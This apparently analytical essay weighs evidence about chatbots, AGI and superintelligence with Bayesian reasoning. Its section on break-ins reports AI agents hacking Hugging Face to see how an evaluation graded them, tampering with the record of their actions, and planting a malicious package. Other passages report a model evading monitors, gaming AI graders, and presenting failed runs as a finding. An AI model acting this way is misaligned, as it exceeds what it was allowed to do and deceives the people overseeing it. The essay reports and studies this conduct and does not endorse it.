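Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, because the claim is a quarter as likely to be true as false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above one should raise belief in the claim, and a ratio below one should lower it. If the ratio is one, even dramatic evidence should leave belief unchanged.

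Take the claim that present methods will lead to superintelligence within ten years. Two readers, Ana and Ben, both start at 20%, then learn that a model under test has broken into a real company's systems. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

Ana thinks a method that leads to superintelligence should already be producing capable, persistent agents. She puts the chance of such an incident at 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, a ratio of 3. Her odds therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. Ben thinks such a method should by now have produced models that can tell a real company from an exercise. He puts the chance of the same incident at 35% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, a ratio of 0.7. His odds therefore fall from 0.25 to 0.175, a probability of about 15%.

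Ana and Ben are judging the same claim, and neither has confused a chatbot with a superintelligence. To make progress, they would have to discuss what a promising method should look like at the halfway point.

People who start with different beliefs can still disagree after seeing the same evidence, even if they agree on how strong it is. Suppose everyone accepts Ana's ratio of 3. A sceptic who starts at 2% rises to about 6%, and someone who starts at 50% rises to 75%. They still disagree strongly, but both have moved up, and enough evidence would bring their estimates close together. Four independent incidents with the same ratio would take the sceptic from 2% to about 62%, but four articles about one incident should count only once.

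Suppose Carla says the break-in proves that AI is out of control, and Dev replies that it proves nothing because someone left the test connected to the internet. Carla is judging whether companies can contain today's agents, while Dev is judging whether superintelligence is coming. Suppose both think the break-in is ten times as likely if companies can't contain their agents as if they can, and equally likely whether or not superintelligence is coming. If they both started at 20% on each claim, they should now think there is about a 71% chance that companies can't contain their agents and still a 20% chance that superintelligence is coming. They agree on both claims, but they seem to disagree because they were talking about "AI" without saying which claim they meant.

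One slogan can also contain several claims. *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents its title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some readers took that as support for the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these readers might not have understood it. The essay counts electricity and the internet as "normal", so a chatbot's performance, whether disappointing or impressive, does little to confirm or refute its thesis.

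### Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% in the standard test. Enthusiasts can cite the near-perfect score on unfamiliar games, while sceptics can cite the 37-point drop without the software that preserved its reasoning.

The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was wrong because only Sol's score came from the standard test. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test, which is still an enormous jump from 7.8%.

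Sceptics are right that the set-up matters a great deal. When the software preserved its working state, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best standard score. TNW also reports that Nvidia built software that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. But the importance of the set-up doesn't support the claim that AI can't learn new games, because people also remember what they have just tried.

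Predictions made before the launch are more informative than explanations made after it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that leading models scored below 1%, and that François Chollet, whose foundation built the games, said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that, after Astra's results, Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. ARC Prize had also guessed that AI would still need more moves than people, even in games it could finish. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than people. Chollet's new forecast is consistent with his foundation's refusal to call Astra AGI, because a system can bring AGI closer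 without being AGI.

Gary Marcus found support for his own theory in the same results. While playing, Astra kept notes on objects and rules in a compact notation it had made up. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Someone who thinks larger language models are enough could cite the same notes, since Astra came up with the notation itself. The two would disagree about likelihoods, as Ana and Ben do. Marcus says outsiders don't know much about how Astra works, so the notes can't yet favour either theory by much.

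Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) argues that AGI hasn't arrived because a system that had crossed the threshold would have ended the dispute over whether it had. But the article also lists four incompatible definitions of AGI, and people who use different definitions would still disagree about a system that met only some of them. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence about whether Astra is AGI.

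Huxiu's better objection is that Astra discards its notation after each game, so it doesn't build up knowledge from one task to the next. The scores are strong evidence that an agent can learn unfamiliar, rule-bound games as efficiently as ordinary people. They are weaker evidence for AGI, even when AGI is defined in terms of learning. We can infer little about superintelligence from them, because ARC Prize compared Astra with the median member of the public who finished each level, and a superintelligence would have to greatly outperform the best humans.

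### Proofs and wrong guesses

In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions only that the proof came via Claude and leaves discussion for the following week. OpenAI says that Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its launch.

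Astra is much less impressive at admitting ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asked models factual questions. Of the questions Astra didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 51% instead of admitting that it didn't know. Sol did so for 92%. Some people conclude from the proofs that AI has overtaken us, and others from the wrong guesses that it isn't intelligent at all.

The 51% is easy to misread because it excludes the questions the model answered correctly. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 51% means about ten wrong answers and ten admissions of ignorance, so it makes something up about 10% of the time, not half the time. Live Science also gives the error rates from OpenAI's internal test, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A critic can quote 51% and a fan 4.2%, and both can call their figure the "hallucination rate". Outsiders can't easily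 reconcile the two figures, and two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI's documentation omits even the number of questions in its test.

An AI can produce reliable proofs and still often guess wrong, because proofs can be checked. It can write a thousand bad proofs on the way to a good one, and the proof checker Lean will reject every bad one. When someone asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, usually nothing rejects a wrong answer before the person reads it. An AI's success at proofs is therefore not a reason to trust a chatbot about medicine.

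The wrong-guess rate is good evidence of how reliable chatbots are as sources of facts. The proofs of 2026, which computers can check line by line, are good evidence that AI can do some mathematics that the best humans had failed to do, and they make superhuman ability in mathematics as a whole much more plausible. Most definitions of AGI require a wide range of abilities, so the proofs strengthen the case for AGI and the wrong guesses weaken it.

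Whether the proofs make a general superintelligence more likely depends on how well the skill transfers to fields without a checker. Someone who thinks the models have learned to reason in general will give the proofs a high likelihood ratio, while someone who attributes the proofs mainly to the checker will give them a ratio near one. Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to struggle with open-ended work in the real world. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which extends the successes beyond mathematics, but only to a closely related field.

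### Epoch's marks

In November 2026, Epoch AI graded six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Hong reports that, of those two, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A sceptic can report that every model failed. An enthusiast can reply that 82% on professional work is extraordinary, and that the previous version of Claude Fable had scored 65% a month earlier. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, Claude Fable gained 17 points from one version to the next, while the score of OpenAI's model did not change.

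The marks are the share of grading criteria that a piece of work met. In their October report, Hong and colleagues call 65% "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The remaining criteria may also be the hardest, so 65% doesn't mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The report looked professional, so a manager who didn't check it could have accepted the false conclusion.

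Epoch also removed a task from the October test because AI had become good enough at it. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks as AI masters them, models will always look bad at what remains. The same caution applies to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which tested models in valuable fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12%, but the test was designed to challenge the most advanced models.

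The required reliability also makes a big difference. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work alone for about 12 hours if success half the time is enough, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. An investor who says it can work through the night and an employer who says nobody should leave it alone for an afternoon could therefore both be telling the truth.

Epoch's results are good evidence that these models can't replace its researchers without supervision, so they count somewhat against calling the models AGI under a definition based on paid work. They don't show that the models are useless, since a person may work faster by correcting a model that gets 82% right than by working alone. They are also weak evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive within ten years, because we would expect failures in 2026 even if present methods were going to produce it in 2035.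 The speed of improvement is more informative, which is a reason to keep testing models on the same tasks instead of replacing the tasks.

### The break-ins

In 2026, models from several companies entered real outside systems while their developers were testing them. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. The Indian Express opinion piece *AI’s real danger is not the future* adds that some agents tried to manipulate the record of their actions, none alerted a human, and people took weeks to notice. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents involving Claude models. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model got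 into a security company's database.

The Indian Express concludes that the problem has shifted from what AI might do one day to what people already can't understand or control. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He works for Sophos, which sells security products, and argues that long-established precautions still determine what happens. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* sees another round of hype. It accuses OpenAI of hinting that the dangerous AI of the future is already here, and argues that this distracts people from what AI companies are choosing to do now.

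All three could be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. The Indian Express asks whether people control today's agents, McKerchar asks what let the agents out, and The Contrarian asks who benefits from the story. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar split between AI safety researchers, who see a failure of alignment, and security practitioners, who see a failure to take basic precautions. They think both groups have a point, and Anthropic's findings support that view. The company believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, but says Claude should behave well even when other protections fail.

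People disagreed about whether Claude had made an honest mistake, and Anthropic changed its own view. In July, it called its first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September, it called them misalignment. Between the two statements, its researchers reran Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and varied the evidence it saw. If the model had been honestly mistaken, clearer signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. They made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. That result is much more likely if the model was reckless than if it was merely confused.

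In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. In another, an unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, though in most reruns it carried on. A commentator who writes about "the incidents" as a group can cite whichever model's behaviour suits the argument.

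Both sides can also cite the statistics. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as severe, though in most of them the model had probably never reached the internet. The first scan, which looked for signs of access, selected 9.2 million for closer review. More alarmingly, when researchers simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The simulation recreated unusual conditions, so this isn't a rate for ordinary use. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which some readers could see as a great improvement and others as still far too often.

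The usual argument that superintelligence would escape human control assumes that the system would resist correction. Anthropic found no concealment in its incidents and no goals beyond the assigned task. The OpenAI agents that tried to manipulate the record came closer to resisting correction. Together, the cases are strong evidence that companies can't yet reliably predict or contain their own agents, especially since Anthropic's tests before release gave no indication of misbehaviour this severe. The cases also make failure with a much more capable system somewhat more likely, but how much more depends on whether safeguards improve faster than models do, and informed people could reasonably disagree about that.

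A clean record can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI says Astra never exceeded the scope of its tasks in security evaluations, while Sol did so in almost half of test cases. But Business Standard reports that OpenAI finds Astra harder to monitor, and that Astra sometimes evaded internal monitors in deliberately adversarial tests. The better a model is at hiding misbehaviour, the weaker a clean record is as evidence that it behaved well.

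### Why both sides always have examples

AI is much better at some tasks than others, so the same test results can support opposite conclusions about how capable it is. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra mastered a toy piano and completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put five dishes in the rack. One reporter could write about a robot that plays the piano and another about a robot that can't do laundry, and both stories would be accurate.

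The same goes for office and laboratory work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed, but it also showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

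An example chosen because it suits an argument is almost worthless as evidence. Anyone who looks for a foolish mistake will find one in both a superb system and a mediocre one, so finding it barely helps to tell them apart. Such mistakes are especially easy to find in popular products. If a chatbot fails once in a thousand requests and receives a million requests a day, it produces a thousand failures daily.

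Averaging benchmark scores doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose which benchmarks to include. Pixel Magazine contrasts two indexes published around Astra's launch. Epoch's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, ranked Astra clearly first. The Artificial Analysis index gave it 61 points, the same as Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's performance is so uneven across tests that changing the mix can make it look like either a breakthrough or a disappointment.

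### What would count as evidence about each kind of system?

Evidence is most useful when people agree beforehand on the claim, the test and the result that would change their minds, and when the testers report every attempt.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Says little about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is reliable enough for some use | Low error rates on a random sample of that use, with the version and settings people have | Frequent errors in the same sample | A proof by an unreleased model; one viral mistake |
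| A system is AGI | Success on the whole range of tasks in a definition chosen beforehand | Lasting failure at abilities that the definition requires | An executive's announcement; one excellent or terrible score |
| Present methods are leading to superintelligence | AI that speeds up AI research more with each generation, and beats the best experts where no checker exists | Progress that levels off despite more computing power and effort | Chatbots' spelling mistakes; a popular new product |

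Which evidence matters for AGI depends on the definition. Under OpenAI's definition, the best evidence would be performance on a large random sample of paid jobs, done unsupervised and to a professional standard. Under Chollet's, it would be performance on new kinds of problems that developers couldn't have prepared for, including some that require a system to use what it learned from earlier ones. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, a test of long-term memory would be more informative than another mathematical proof.

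Nobody can test a superintelligence, so evidence about it has to be indirect. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as three. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. These findings are more relevant than chatbot mistakes, because the usual account of how superintelligence would arise involves AI improving AI. But an intelligence explosion would require the speed-up to keep growing, and a constant speed-up would only make discoveries arrive sooner. Repeating the estimate over time with the same method would show whether the speed-up is growing.

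Evidence that a superintelligence is coming doesn't show whether people could control it. It would be reassuring if safeguards developed on weaker models kept working on stronger ones without major changes, and worrying if each new generation got around the safeguards that had worked on the previous one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes five severity levels for loss-of-control incidents, meant to help policymakers decide when to intervene. If governments and companies adopted such a scale before the next incident, they would at least be using the same levels when they argued about how severe it was.

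## Is it always a mistake to treat the three together?

Some people discuss chatbots, AGI and superintelligence together because they think each is turning into the next. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz splits this view into three beliefs that a person can accept one at a time: that AI can do what it already does, that it will do a lot more, and that within our lifetimes it will do nearly everything better than we can. He accepts all three, but complains that most people haven't accepted even the first, because they have used only ChatGPT, "for harmless trifles", and remember its old mistakes.

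The case for a single path rests on the methods companies use, the speed of progress, the work models now do on their successors, and the lack of an obvious barrier at human level.

### The same companies, and roughly the same methods

OpenAI sells ChatGPT, its president thinks AGI may have arrived, and its chief executive talks about a ramp of superintelligence. The same research programme is behind all three: the company trains a large model to predict text, trains it further to carry out tasks, sells the result and starts on a bigger one.

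In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that let outsiders check part of this story. They give the perplexity of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved a great deal. The models still became far more capable during those three years, and he attributes nearly all of that progress to the later stages of training and to models that reason before they answer.

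The companies have extended the same methods only in a loose sense. They kept the foundation but had to find a new method when text prediction stopped improving. Anyone who expects the path to continue is counting on them to find another when it is needed.

Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet, would probably bet against them. He told Musser that such a system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason much better. Inefficiency may be a reason not to call a system AGI, but it is a weaker reason to think the path ends, because an inefficient machine can still outperform people. Chess programs examine millions of positions where a grandmaster considers a few dozen, and they beat every grandmaster. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so an inefficient system could meet his definition.

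### How fast tasks are getting longer

The most cited evidence of speed comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much faster, but it still fails half the tasks of that length.

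The first study used 170 tasks and 13 models, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). GPT-2, from 2019, completed no task that took a person more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. By November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

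In 2025 METR projected that models would reach a month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Reaching that from 27 hours takes about 2.6 more doublings, which would happen around September 2027 at the present pace and around June 2028 even at the old pace.

Extending the trend has worked reasonably well so far. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a guess, made early in 2026 and almost immediately judged too low, that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The guess turned out to be close, though METR has changed its tasks since.

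The measurements are less reliable than the smooth line suggests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the deeper objection that nobody has a scale for AI like a thermometer's, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. Benchmarks can usually show which model is better, but not how much better. If Lewis is right, we can say that models are moving along the path but not that they are halfway to superintelligence.

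Work inside companies also looks harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is a horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that AI gets tasks right 80% of the time when they are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google, and argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. METR's choice of baseline explains part of the gap, because its times are for a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. Researchers may also give AI harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

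A bigger limitation is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. Models did much worse when METR tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work. The horizon is therefore strong evidence that models are quickly approaching superhuman ability in programming, but much weaker evidence that they are approaching it in every field.

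### Models that help build models

If a company hands more of its coding and experiments to its models, the next model arrives sooner, does a larger share of the work, and speeds up the one after that. This process, which I. J. Good described in 1965, is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that it frightens people because each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe before it starts helping to build another.

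Models already do a good deal of the work in AI research. At OpenAI, the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. People still supply most of the ideas. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report, the researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited humans with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Researchers working on text prediction had developed some solutions with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

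METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for the same thing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the company's test scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

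Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress was at most slightly faster than twice its usual pace. Either they overestimate the gain, or much of the work they do faster isn't what limits research. METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

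Models plainly speed up AI research. It is less clear that they could run it, because that requires deciding which questions are worth asking. Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the exercise with better models, and a paper that reviewers accepted would be more informative than another doubling of the time horizon.

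### The human level as an arbitrary point

Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who revived the idea of general AI when it was unfashionable, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Engineers have no reason to stop where evolution did, and chess programs went straight past the human level. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) remark in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen is only good at chess compared with other humans, and that writing a program to beat him is no longer especially difficult.

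The human level may be less arbitrary for language models than Goertzel thinks, at least on tasks where nobody can check the answers. These models learn from what people have written, and imitation might take them only to about the level of those people. If a computer can check the answers, though, a model can also learn from its own attempts and surpass the people it imitated.

Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. This may be true of his own work, but in 2026 AI helped to settle an 87-year-old mathematical problem, which most people couldn't have done on their own. He can consistently expect machines to surpass us and think that Astra hasn't done so.

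Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, reject generality as a goal. Like Chollet, they point out that humans aren't fully general, and they add that we don't notice our own blind spots. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every problem. With limited energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that tries to cover them all. AI development might then produce thousands of superhuman specialists instead of a single superintelligence.

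The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It averages over every conceivable problem, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. That is why one model can both translate a letter and fix a program. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised a different objection, that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain ever has enough, which seems fair.

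The paper proposes replacing AGI with the idea of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that we can't. Most newspaper readers would call that superintelligence. The paper gives reasons to doubt the usual approach to building AGI and the term itself, but the goal it proposes is more or less the same.

### Is AGI already behind us?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who said in 2023 that AGI had arrived, place it earlier on the path because language models could by then do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas now explains this by calling language an "AGI-complete" task. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a great deal about the world, which it can then use for other tasks.

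People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and thought are separate in humans. This is the obvious objection to treating a machine's mastery of language as evidence of general ability. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division. He may be right, but then mastery of language is evidence of general ability in a machine even though it isn't in a person, and he needs evidence from machines to show that this is so. Goldfeder and colleagues, who also name a 2026 paper by Chen and others among the claims that AGI has arrived, disagree that language alone is enough. They bring up Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine could walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

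If AGI did arrive in 2023, it was much less of an event than people had expected. It would also mean that we have lived with AGI for more than three years without an intelligence explosion, so anyone who uses this definition can't also treat its arrival as a sign that superintelligence is months away.

### The forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts for advanced AI. The main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has once it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the group's forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as August, the most bullish of them, Daniel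 Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They reached these dates in several ways:

| What they extended or modelled | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
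| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on Anthropic's staff and data, and the forecasters call METR's report their biggest source. From that report, they estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They openly say that their model was wrong and that they haven't worked out why, which is a reason to be cautious about its next forecast.

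Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear an AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

A superhuman AI researcher would be superhuman in one profession, so it wouldn't be a superintelligence, although headlines about 2027 can make the two sound the same. The forecasters think it would quickly improve itself into something much broader. They may be right, but their prediction depends on the open-ended abilities for which there is the least evidence.

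### Why a short path might still mean slow change

Kapoor and colleagues published their position on the same day as the AI Futures Project. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They disagree with the Project about what would happen next. They think how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on the speed of the technology. AI may well discover drugs faster, for instance, but patients won't get them any sooner if clinical trials still take years. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the effects to arrive over decades, "not months or years".

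People who expect superintelligence soon often reply that it would easily overcome such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism, and they are right that it tends to end the discussion before anyone has examined institutions such as hospitals and regulators.

But their argument works better for benefits than for harms. A new medicine needs the cooperation of doctors, regulators and patients, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone's cooperation, and slow procurement didn't protect the company. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this, since they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Still, their case for gradual change doesn't show that the dangers will be gradual too.

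### From misbehaving models to a dangerous superintelligence

Even if chatbots gradually develop into superintelligence, what is true of a chatbot may not be true of a superintelligence. A tadpole turns into a frog gradually, but it loses its gills along the way, while its genes stay the same. To know whether a particular feature of chatbots will survive the change, we need to know what causes it.

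The argument from misbehaviour in current models to danger from superintelligence most needs its missing premises stated. "Claude broke into a real company, so a superintelligence would be a threat to humanity" is incomplete even if Claude's descendants become superintelligent. It also assumes that whatever makes today's models misbehave will still be present in a superintelligence, and that people won't have learned to correct or contain it by then.

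The best reason to believe this premise is that one likely cause of misbehaviour is built into the training. Companies reward models for results that a grader scores highly, and a model can learn to please the grader instead of doing what the user wanted. Mowshowitz sees this in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will like, even when the user intended something else. The same kind of training has produced much of the recent progress, so companies have a strong reason to do more of it. Astra's mix of high intelligence and low wisdom also counts against the hope that misbehaviour comes only from a lack of intelligence and will disappear as models get smarter.

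Lifland and colleagues think companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably do what people intend. If companies then used it to develop its successors, the speed of the work would make this problem worse, because a flaw could pass from one generation to the next before anyone noticed.

There are also decent reasons for doubt. Some newer Claude models behaved severely badly much less often than Mythos 5 when Anthropic simulated its break-in, so the problem responds to effort, at least in part. Companies are making more of that effort. OpenAI's recorded working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, although that measures work and not success. The methods may change again as well, as they did when reasoning models arrived, and take some of the present causes with them. (They could equally bring new ones.)

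Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the doomers' argument and noticing how much more plausible it sounds, since an AI that can design a deadly virus can also design a vaccine. This is a good reason not to forget the benefits, but it doesn't address the doomers' premise, because a system can be enormously useful and still be out of control.

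The premise is not far-fetched, but I would not call it established, and its plausibility depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it comes in 2028, its makers will probably have trained it much as they train today's models, with little time to fix what is wrong with them, so today's misbehaviour is a serious warning. If it comes in 2060 by a method like the one Bach has in mind, we can learn very little about it from the habits of GPT-6.2 Astra. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have better reason to worry about the break-ins than people who expect it much later.

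The comforting version of the inference needs the same premise. If someone argues that Claude is polite and helpful, so a superintelligence descended from it would be too, they are assuming that the causes of that good behaviour will persist. This may be harder to defend than the gloomy version, because a model that people can still correct has reasons to behave well that a superintelligence might not have.

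## Which ways of speaking keep the three apart, and do they work?

Even people who think chatbots are turning into superintelligence need a way to say which stage they mean. Researchers have proposed numbered levels, test scores, lists of dangerous abilities and new names, and editors have written rules for reporters.

### Numbered levels

Google DeepMind's scale, set out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), borrows the idea of numbered levels from self-driving cars. A speaker using it says whether a system is narrow or general, and how well it performs compared with people. Level 1 is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2 is at least as good as the median skilled adult, Level 3 reaches the top 10% of skilled adults, Level 4 the top 1%, and Level 5 outperforms everyone. A general system's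 level depends on how well it does most cognitive tasks, so it can be superhuman at a few and still be at Level 1.

In 2023, someone using this scale would have said "ChatGPT is at Level 1" instead of "ChatGPT is AGI". The Decoder used the scale well in the subheading "On a scale of 0 to superhuman AI, ChatGPT is a 1". But the official name for a general system at Level 1 is "Emerging AGI", and anyone who leaves out "Emerging" is claiming that the system is AGI.

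The scale is useful for showing how far apart other definitions of AGI are. Morris and colleagues place Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's definition at Level 1 and the one in OpenAI's Charter at about Level 4.

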